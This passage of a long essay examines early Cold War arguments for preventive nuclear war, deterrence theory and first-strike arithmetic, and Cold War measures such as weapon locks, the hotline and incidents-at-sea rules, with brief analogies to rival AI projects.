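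However, much of this material is about pre-emption, because the board was concerned about an enemy preparing a surprise attack. Gentile tends to treat pre-emption and preventive war as one idea. His papers show convincingly that planners wanted the option of striking first, but they are weaker evidence that planners wanted to use the bomb to preserve the US monopoly.

### What the bombs could have done

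It was doubtful from the start that force would work, because the United States had very few bombs. Lackey, citing the historian David Rosenberg, puts the stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and no more than 50 in 1948. Russell did not know this. When someone at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he said "some people who knew" had told him so.

The bombs were also hard to deliver. They weighed around 10,000 pounds, and only the largest bombers could carry them, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946 and called Pincher, relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, which Lackey dates to 1948, no bomber completed its mission as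 planned.

The planners also had limited information about targets. The Soviet Union was closed to foreigners, and much of their information came from old maps and aerial photographs captured from the Germans. A strike aimed only at the Soviet bomb project would have needed details of mines, laboratories and reactors that Moscow was keeping secret. The war plans instead targeted the industries that supported the Soviet war effort, such as oil, transport and aircraft. These were largely in cities, so attacking them would have killed a great many civilians, and the 1947 plan counted the suffering as a bonus.

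In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported on whether such an attack would succeed. The Harmon report assumed atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the strikes to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but not to stop the Soviet army from advancing westward or break the population's will to fight. The strikes might even strengthen that will by making Soviet propaganda about America look true. The committee still valued the atomic offensive as the only way to do serious damage quickly, but its findings implied that the bombing would begin a long war and would not be enough to win it.

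Lackey concludes that a preventive war in 1948 would have produced a massacre in Russia and then a Soviet occupation of continental Western Europe. That may be slightly too confident, since nobody knows how Stalin's government would have reacted to losing several cities. Japan surrendered after losing two, but it had already lost most of its navy and its empire was collapsing, whereas the Soviet army of 1948 was undefeated and stationed in the middle of Germany. The term A in the inequality above would have had to include the Soviet conquest of Western Europe, which the war was supposed to protect.

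### Why Washington said no

Quester's explanation, as Blackwell summarises it, is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, makes the same case in detail. The author's name is blacked out in the released copy, but he worked at the University of Maryland, where Quester taught, and is very likely Quester.

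He accepts that the United States had few bombs and a shrunken army, but he thinks this explains little, since a government intent on keeping its monopoly would have built more bombs and kept more troops. American experts did overestimate how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, but he doesn't think this explains much either, because a rival's bomb ten years away is still worth worrying about. He is left with a moral explanation. Americans believed that whoever starts a war is to blame for it, and most officials who heard the idea of preventive war dismissed it out of hand.

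This argument is persuasive about the officials' instincts, but it probably gives those instincts too much credit for the absence of a preventive war. No president during the monopoly had both an arsenal capable of stopping the Soviet bomb program and good intelligence that a Soviet bomb was close. Officials therefore never had to decide whether to reject, on moral grounds, a plan that looked likely to work.

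*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's policy paper of April 1950, gave both moral and practical reasons against preventive war. It predicted that the public would rally behind such a war, but said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable international order afterwards. On the practical side, the paper said that atomic weapons could deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war. But the Joint Chiefs believed that if war came in 1950, Soviet forces could immediately overrun Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. *NSC 68* ruled out preventive war but kept the option of pre-emption, meaning a first strike if a Soviet attack was clearly on its way.

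Truman put his own view more bluntly in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was applying ideas from a later period, when deterrence had become policy, and that planners in the 1940s thought mainly about winning a war.

The temptation to wage preventive war outlasted the monopoly. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, so the United States would have a large but shrinking advantage for a few years. Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset" in the title of an article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954. Reviewers in a discussion for H-Diplo, a diplomatic history forum, note his argument that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought. Quester could still be right that the idea never came close to becoming policy, since a government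 can be strongly tempted by such a war and still decide against it.

In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless and ruinous arms race might force them to ask whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By August 1954 he was telling reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. His reason was mostly practical: people imagined a quick police action to avoid a catastrophe, he said, but a war that left several cities in ruins was simply war. At the end of that year his administration adopted a written policy that rejected preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

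### How the predictions turned out

The advocates were right that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, and it got one sooner than most American officials expected. Experts usually forecast 1952 or later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Groves had predicted that it would not happen before 1965, if ever. The advocates were also right that a later war would be much worse. By the mid-1950s both sides had hydrogen bombs, and a single one could do more damage than the entire American stockpile of 1947.

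Advocates of preventive war expected a nuclear war between the great powers, and so far they have been wrong. In a 1948 article, Russell listed the ways the US-Soviet rivalry might end. He thought a lasting division of the world into two blocs unlikely, and a Russian return to capitalism too improbable to rank. Both happened, one after the other, without the nuclear war he expected.

How much the absence of a nuclear war counts against the argument depends on how confident the advocate was. Suppose one person in 1948 gave a 90 percent chance of nuclear war by the end of the century, and another gave 10 percent. The peaceful outcome had a 10 percent chance under the first forecast and a 90 percent chance under the second, so it favours the second by nine to one. Against a 40 percent forecast, it favours the 10 percent forecast by only 0.9 to 0.6, or three to two. The outcome is therefore strong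 evidence against claims that war was practically inevitable, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the risk was intolerable. Under the inequality, a 40 percent chance of a war ten times as bad as the preventive war would have justified a preventive war that worked.

The Pentagon study also argues that preventive war in the 1940s will look criminally unnecessary in hindsight if nobody uses a nuclear weapon before 2045, but that the case for it will look much stronger if more cities are destroyed. People will feel that way, but the outcome of a decision doesn't show whether it was reckless or careful. It is fairer to judge the advocates by what they could have known in 1948.

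The advocates of preventive war could not have known that the peace would last, but they had reason to doubt that an attack would work. Although the size of the US stockpile was secret, the size of the Soviet army was known, and anyone recommending nuclear war should have found out more than Russell did. Anderson and Matthews have less excuse, because when they spoke the Harmon report was more than a year old and the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

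### Keeping a monopoly by force

Even if the attack had worked or Stalin had given in, the Soviet Union would still have had its physicists, its uranium and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. To keep it disarmed, somebody would have had to occupy the country or inspect it indefinitely, with the right to go anywhere and the power to punish violations. The Pentagon study describes a scenario in which the United States imposes the Baruch Plan by destroying one Soviet city after another until Moscow accepts. Moscow would then have agreed out of fear, and the international authority, now working in a country that hated it, would still have had to survey the same mines and run the same plants as under the original plan.

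Russell understood that winning a preventive war would not be enough to end the danger. He wanted the winning alliance to impose itself on the whole world and remain uniquely powerful until the world had been educated into sanity, and he thought re-educating Russia might take thirty years. According to Blackwell, Quester judged that preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" its supporters wanted. Later strikes on nuclear facilities in Iraq and Iran have raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and threats against rival AI projects would raise it too.

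Britain, France and China followed the Soviet Union in building the bomb, all by 1964. To remain the only nuclear power, the United States would have had to stop all of them, including two allies, and then watch every other country that acquired reactors and trained physicists. Szilard thought small countries would be easy to stop with ordinary tanks and aircraft. But the US government would still have had to be willing to fight in each new case, even decades later, after people had forgotten the danger that justified the first war.

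## Living with the danger: the case for deterrence

A theory of how to live without the American nuclear monopoly appeared in 1946, three years before the monopoly ended. Oppenheimer had described the atomic bomb as a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation, because a government that destroys its enemy's cities gains little if it loses its own hours or days later.

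Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had existed to win wars, would now have almost no useful purpose except to avert them. The first step was to make sure the United States could hit back after an atomic attack. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attacker, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance. But he thought the bomb would encourage aggression if a country could use it without suffering the same in return.

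The argument that nobody needs to end the nuclear danger starts with deterrence. If both sides have second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, neither gains by striking first. Deterrence also avoids the question of which side must make concessions first, which made the Baruch Plan so hard to agree on. Neither side has to disarm, admit inspectors or win a war. Each government only has to protect its own weapons and want its country to survive.

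### Why striking first has to gain nothing

In the 1950s many people assumed that this balance came automatically once both sides could deliver nuclear weapons. Albert Wohlstetter disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He pointed out that bombers parked in the open were not a second-strike force, because a surprise attack could destroy them before they took off.

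In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) used a Western gunfight to explain why deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Each gunman can kill the other, but only the one who shoots first lives, so both are quick to draw. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling estimated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving.

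He also put the problem into a small model. Score peace as 1 and a war in which both sides attack at once as 0. A side that achieves surprise gets h, and its victim gets −h. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance P that its rival will attack whatever happens, through madness or by mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph on average, and striking first is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

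P < 1 − h

If a surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, with h at 0.9, a government has reason to strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above 10 percent. With h at 0.2, that chance would have to be above 80 percent. Second-strike forces work by lowering h. When any attack brings full retaliation, a surprise attack is no better than a simultaneous one, so h is zero, and a government has no reason to strike first even if it is almost certain war is coming.

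In this model, P is either above the threshold or not, so one side's fear doesn't increase the other's. But it can when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence that an attack has begun, which makes it more likely to fire by mistake, and that frightens its rival. A government whose forces can survive an attack has time to check whether a warning is real before it fires.

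### A second-strike force in numbers

Suppose each side has 400 missiles with one warhead apiece, and 100 surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack. Each missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If one side fires all its missiles, one at each target, it destroys 200. The other side has 200 left, twice what it needs, and the attacker has none. To cut the survivors to 100, the attacker would have to fire two missiles at each target, which takes 800 missiles.

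More generally, if the defender has N missiles, each shot succeeds with probability k, and the attacker fires m shots at each target, then

survivors = N × (1 − k)^m

In Schelling's example, an attacker that wants to leave the defender with only 100 missiles needs about 200 of its own if the defender starts with 200, 800 if the defender starts with 400, and 2,400 if the defender starts with 800. Large forces are therefore harder to disarm than small ones, and a rival would have to hide far more extra missiles to gain anything by cheating. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows that cutting arsenals can make a first strike more tempting.

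Accurate missiles can also make a first strike more tempting. If each shot succeeds 80 percent of the time, the same attack by 400 missiles leaves only 80, fewer than the 100 needed, although neither side has added a missile. If only one side improves its accuracy this way, its rival has a reason to fire at the first sign of an attack, even if the warning is false, so the side with the better missiles is in more danger than before. Putting several warheads on each missile has a similar effect. At 50 percent accuracy, an attacker with single-warhead missiles uses an average of two for each missile it destroys. With three warheads aimed at different targets, one missile destroys an average of 1.5.

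Missile defence can make a first strike more attractive, even though interceptors kill nobody. Suppose one country can intercept 150 warheads and its rival has 400. If the rival attacks first with all 400, 250 get through and ruin the country. If the country with interceptors strikes first and leaves its rival with 200 warheads, only 50 get through in retaliation. Because the interceptors are much more useful to an attacker than to a victim, the rival will probably build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. Interceptors that protect missile bases and leave cities exposed have the opposite effect, because more missiles survive to retaliate.

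Submarines solve most of this problem. If 100 of the 400 missiles were on submarines that nobody could find, those 100 would be enough to deter an attack, however accurate the other side's missiles became. Schelling accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, but he hoped that detecting them would turn out to be impossible.

### How much retaliation is enough

That example depends heavily on the requirement of 100 surviving weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, at various times defined a sufficient force as one that could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy at least half of Soviet industry. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought such estimates absurdly high. He argued that no political aim is worth losing a few cities for, and that no general can promise that a first strike will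 destroy every weapon. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command was sure of destroying 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. If Waltz is right, better accuracy and missile defence matter much less than they do in the example, because five surviving weapons might deter an attack as well as a hundred.

Waltz, a political scientist, thought nuclear weapons removed miscalculation, a common cause of war. In 1914 Germany and France thought their forces were evenly matched, yet each hoped to win. Leaders considering a conventional war are unsure whether they will win, but nuclear weapons make them unsure whether their country will survive, and that doubt makes them careful. Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, similarly stressed how cautiously the two superpowers treated each other.

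Waltz set three conditions for nuclear deterrence. Part of a state's nuclear force must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set off the weapons by accident or without authority. Deterrence between rival AI projects would need equivalents of all three.

An old puzzle about deterrence is whether anyone should believe a threat to retaliate. Once an attack has destroyed a country's cities, retaliating won't bring them back and may provoke a second attack. Waltz answers that the attacker can't count on such restraint. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", which works because everyone knows that leaders under pressure may misread events or lose control of them. This answer is convincing, but it also means that deterrence can't reduce the annual risk to zero,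 because part of what deters is the real possibility that a crisis will get out of hand. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, even asks whether we really want to reduce the risk of nuclear war, given that deterrence depends on that risk.

The threat is also harder to believe when it protects an ally. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy that if he used nuclear weapons, the main aim should be to show the Soviets American resolve and the risk of wider war, not to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to strike first in earnest. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, which describes the memo, rightly finds Schelling's advice hard to reconcile with his work on stability. Waltz thought Western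 Europe was safe anyway, because the United States plainly cared about it more than the Soviet Union did and *might* retaliate.

### The long peace and its rival explanations

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years after 1945 "the long peace". He meant that relations among the great powers had been stable, as E-International Relations explains, and he knew that the period also had many limited wars, revolutions and massacres. Defenders of deterrence treat this peace as their best evidence.

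The absence of great-power war since 1945 may be less remarkable than it looks. The political scientist Jack Levy put the probability of 44 years without such a war at about 0.005, given the record of the previous five centuries. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, looked instead at each pair of major powers since 1816. About a third of the years in which a pair was at peace began a stretch of at least 42 years without war between them. Britain and France went 125 years without war, through arms races and invasion scares, and without nuclear weapons. However, this calculation treats each pair separately, and it is much rarer for all the great powers to stay at peace with one another at once. The peace probably still needs explaining, though less urgently than Levy's figure suggests.

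Waltz attributed the peace between the great powers to nuclear weapons and to there being only two superpowers, which made it obvious who threatened whom. The second cause disappeared with the Soviet Union in 1991. The great powers have still not fought each other, which suggests that nuclear weapons were the more important cause.

John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons neither underpinned this stability nor seriously threatened it. In his view, developed countries were already turning away from major war with each other, and memories of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from starting a third even without nuclear weapons. He therefore expected such countries to remain at peace even where nobody had nuclear weapons. This is hard to test because nearly every relevant country has had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

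The evidence from before 1945 weakens Mueller's argument. Brodie thought revulsion against war was probably deeper and more widespread in the 1930s than ever before, and war came anyway. *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis's reply to Mueller, points out that a government can rationally start a war it doesn't expect to win if it thinks peace would be worse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a major power would still start a large war of conquest in Europe, though against a country without nuclear weapons.

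Deterrence theory predicts that states will be careful where both sides can retaliate and much is at stake, and bolder elsewhere. This fits the Cold War well. Waltz notes that there was not even a skirmish along the long border between Eastern and Western Europe, while the United States fought for years in Vietnam. The prediction also fits the war in Ukraine, where NATO countries have armed Ukraine but have not fought Russia themselves. Avey (2023) describes conventional war between nuclear-armed states as exceedingly rare.

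Deterrence does not explain why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that could not retaliate. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) attributes this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that decent states don't use these weapons. A taboo predicts restraint even where retaliation is impossible, but it doesn't predict that great powers will avoid conventional war. Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) lists the wars in which only one side had the bomb, including Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Britain's war with Argentina. Nobody used it in any of them. Argentina had no bomb and no nuclear-armed protector, so fear of retaliation can't have restrained Britain.

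Some of this restraint may have had causes other than the taboo, since nuclear weapons are of little use against guerrillas and would have been far out of proportion in the Falklands. The taboo also took time to form. Waltz thinks President Eisenhower's nuclear threats may have helped end the Korean War in 1953, and Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo. Scouras reports that Tannenwald and others now see the taboo as increasingly fragile.

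Of the three explanations, deterrence best explains why nuclear powers have rarely fought each other, and the taboo best explains why they have not used nuclear weapons on anyone else. Mueller may be partly right about why nuclear powers have rarely fought each other, but we can't tell how much his explanation accounts for because we can't observe a Cold War without nuclear weapons.

### Objections to deterrence

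Waltz argues that deterrence can work even on leaders who don't weigh costs sensibly, as long as they don't want to lose everything. His examples are rulers whom outsiders thought irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain as soon as British troops looked likely to come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya kept his 1977 border fighting with Egypt within limits. Hitler is the hardest case. Waltz concedes that Hitler would probably have wanted to use nuclear weapons in 1945 whatever the consequences for Germany, but suggests that Hitler's officers might have disobeyed, and that no one would press a nuclear-armed country to the point of total defeat.

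That reply makes safety depend on the judgment of the desperate leader's enemies as well. It also does little to address the danger from leaders who are sane but badly informed. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz and Sagan disagree about whether military organizations can be trusted to prevent accidents.

A second objection is that deterrence makes small wars safer to start. If both sides are confident that neither will risk a nuclear war, one may seize a little territory and expect to get away with it. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. In the spring of 1999, about a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out over the next two months, and hundreds of soldiers died on each side.

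Waltz had allowed for a war like Kargil. He wrote that deterrence does not cover disputed territory, because nobody believes a state would risk destruction for it. India also kept its forces from crossing the Line of Control, which is the kind of caution he expected. But he also argued that states have little incentive to fight if they can make only small gains, and that nuclear weapons had not led their newer owners into military adventures. Kargil counts against both claims, and any such war might grow into a larger one.

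The moral objection is that deterrence involves being always ready to kill millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Schelling openly compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages, with each side holding the other's women and children. He preferred weapons that could hit only cities, because they give their owner no reason to strike first. Many people believe it is wrong to intend a wrongful act, even on a condition that may never arise.

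Defenders usually answer that the threat exists so that nobody has to carry it out, and Scouras records the argument that it has saved many lives by preventing large conventional wars. These arguments will not persuade anyone who thinks it wrong to hold people hostage however well it works, and the lives saved would count for little if deterrence failed once on a large scale. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence for the time being, on condition that governments used the time to move towards disarmament. On that view, the world still needs an endpoint, even though deterrence may be tolerable for a while.

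### Why defenders think abolition is riskier

In 1946, Brodie saw the main danger of abolishing nuclear weapons. If every country gave up the bomb and one secretly kept or rebuilt it, that country would have a monopoly nobody else knew about. He called this one of the most disastrous situations imaginable, and thought any ban would need safeguards that were practically 100 percent effective. The missile arithmetic supports him, because ten hidden warheads could be decisive against a rival with no missiles but would hardly matter against one with 400.

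Schelling added that abolishing nuclear weapons would not abolish war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, and within six years a country at war had invented and used them. He expected that in a disarmed world a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to destroy everyone else's facilities first. In a serious crisis, each would have to assume that the others had started rebuilding, and whoever finished first could attack or dictate terms. He called this "a nervous world". In his earlier model, abolition would raise h because being first would again be a great advantage.

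A nuclear war after abolition would probably begin with a handful of weapons, whereas one today could involve thousands. Schelling gives this difference little weight. If abolition made a nuclear war three times as likely but a tenth as destructive, it would still reduce the expected harm by 70 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and Scouras concludes that we often can't say whether cutting arsenals would do good or harm on balance.

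Schelling also compared a disarmed world in a crisis with an armed world at a calm moment. In 2009 he saw no sign of a new arms race among the existing nuclear powers and good prospects for further American and Russian cuts. He did not want to trade away that "nuclear quiet". Since then, New START has expired and the world's stockpile of usable warheads has begun to grow.

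## Cold War measures that lowered the yearly risk

Deterrence gives a government a reason not to attack, but it does not stop a bomb from falling from a damaged aircraft, an officer from firing without orders, or a warning system from reporting missiles that aren't there. From the late 1950s, officials and engineers worked on these dangers separately, with locks, procedures, telegraph lines and treaties. Each measure made one route to nuclear use less likely, but the weapons remained, so people had to keep every measure working.

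### Accidents

As a safeguard, crews kept the fissile core of early American bombs apart from the explosives until they were about to arm the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States changed to sealed bombs with the core already inside. These were always ready to use, but only switches and circuits prevented an accidental nuclear explosion.

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, were less sure. Sandia's 1959 study, published with other declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the bombs had to stay ready. The study also warned that an accident might look like the start of a surprise attack.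 In 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the breakup triggered arming steps that normally needed a person.

Designers now put the parts that fire a warhead behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. Two switches, called strong links, let power through only if each receives its own signal, one from a person and the other from sensors that detect the expected flight path. Firing also requires a part called the weak link, which fails early in a fire or crash, so the warhead can no longer fire by the time the barrier fails. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets the maximum chance of a nuclear explosion at one in a million per accident.

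Air Force aircraft had 25 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and January 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. The weapons of those years did not meet today's safety standard, under which the chance of a nuclear explosion in at least one of the 25 would have been about one in 40,000. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they couldn't calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a crash or fire, and they listed four types that needed urgent attention. Senior officials chose more studies and gradual improvement, on the grounds that no accidental detonation had happened yet.

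That was poor reasoning. Even if each accident had carried a 1 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, ten thousand times the modern limit, the United States would have had a 78 percent chance of getting through all 25 without one.

The other way to reduce the risk was to have fewer accidents. From 1961, Strategic Air Command kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack on its bases could not destroy all its bombers. In January 1966, one of these B-52s collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain. Conventional explosives in some of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and another bomb lay in the sea for months. In January 1968, a second B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland, and its four bombs broke up.

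The United States stopped the bomber flights after the Thule accident. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) notes that senior defence officials had been trying to end them for several years. By then the country had more than 1,700 long-range missiles in silos and submarines. These were safer than bombers kept in the air, and with them the United States no longer needed the flights to be sure it could retaliate.

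### Unauthorised use

In late 1960 a congressional committee inspected American nuclear weapons at bases in Europe. On one German runway it found a fighter with a German pilot in the cockpit and live American bombs underneath. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said that if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist travelling with the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

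Agnew backed a better solution, the permissive action link, which is a lock on or inside the weapon that prevents arming until somebody enters a code. Whoever holds the code controls the weapon, even if somebody else has the weapon. President Kennedy halted deliveries of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would fire them.

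His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described what the locks could do in a memo attached to the order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He thought the available hardware would probably give decisive protection against a single deranged person and would deter troops from firing without permission during a crisis. It could not guarantee that a stolen weapon would be useless, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Later models disable themselves if somebody tries. Wiesner expected the whole programme to be finished by August 1964, but in 1974, when two NATO members were fighting each other, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no such locks.

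The two-person rule forbids anyone to work on a nuclear weapon alone, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule works well against one person's breakdown or malice but offers little protection if both believe the same false report.

Locks did not determine who was authorized to order an attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time or no way to reach him. This helped deterrence, since killing the president would not have prevented retaliation. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until October 1968, standing orders called for a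 full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whether or not China was involved.

President Johnson revised those orders, and later presidents withdrew advance permission in stages. The last formal permission, which the head of North American air defence had held since the 1960s, appears to have ended in 1992, according to Knight-Boyle. American submarine crews could technically fire without a code from outside until 1997. No one is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority in that time. This record is encouraging, but for most of the Cold War it depended more on the crews' discipline than on locks.

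### Misread warnings and crises

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. The idea of a direct line dated from at least 1958 but had made no progress. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States proposed a line in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

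The hotline linked Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, not telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) specifies a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side received the other's exact words.

Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages over the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The official American history published with the memorandum credits the line with preventing a misunderstanding about US fleet movements. Miller's account is more mixed. Johnson used the line to reassure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger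 sent a hotline message to keep up the pressure on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan. The hotline removes delay and garbling, but leaders can use it to threaten each other as easily as to reassure each other.

Later agreements specified what governments had to report. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or of unidentified objects on its warning screens, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government judges that risk for itself, so a government that has just had an embarrassing false alarm has a reason to decide that it doesn't qualify.

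The 1971 agreement also required each country to give notice of missile tests that would cross its border in the other's direction. Tests inside a country's own territory still came without warning until the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), which covers every launch of a long-range missile from land or sea. The launching country must give the planned date, the launch area and the place where the warheads will land at least 24 hours ahead. If a missile then appears on radar when and where expected, the crew watching has an innocent explanation for it.

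### Rules for ships and aircraft

The sea was one of the most likely places for an accidental clash. American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft flew mock attacks over them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

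The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 sets mostly practical rules for the American and Soviet navies. Captains must keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Complaints go through naval attachés, and officers from the two navies meet every year to review them.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In October 1973, when almost 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war, the two fleets had no serious incidents. Relations between the two governments had also improved by 1972, which might explain part of the drop. But relations were bad again by 1985, when the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were still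 "way down" from their level in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. So the agreement was probably responsible for a good part of the decline.

The annual meeting seems to have mattered as much as the rules. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused the Soviet navy of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around one American ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. Lehman later said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, the harassment stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

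Even so, we can't calculate how much sixty fewer incidents a year reduced the risk of nuclear war, because nobody knows how many such incidents could have led to one.

### The risk reduction centres

In 1983 two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, sponsored a report proposing centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Several scares that autumn, including a Soviet false alarm, made the idea more popular. A 1987 agreement was narrower than the senators had wanted. It created a permanent channel, which staff test every two hours, for the notices that other treaties required.

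According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year and handled more than 25,000 notices under New START. Most were routine, but on 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, the State Department used the centre to tell Moscow that the American alert was "not directed at Russia".

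Their other example is a failure in 1995, when Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket. The news never reached the crews watching for missiles, and Russian forces went on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the crews, which is plausible because that centre is part of the defence ministry. They concede that little public evidence connects the centres to the absence of accidental war. Message counts aren't such evidence, since they show only that people used the line.

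### Arms racing and the pressure to strike first

The most ambitious treaties limited the nuclear forces themselves. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted missile defences, which can encourage a first strike. According to its preamble, limiting defences would slow the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. 100 interceptors hardly mattered against a rival with thousands of warheads, so neither side needed to build more missiles to overcome them.

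In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) also produced a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers. The freeze did not cover warheads, and both sides put several on each missile, which made a first strike more tempting. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited such missiles, but the United States never ratified it. SALT made the competition more predictable but did little to reduce it, and the world's warhead total kept rising until 1986.

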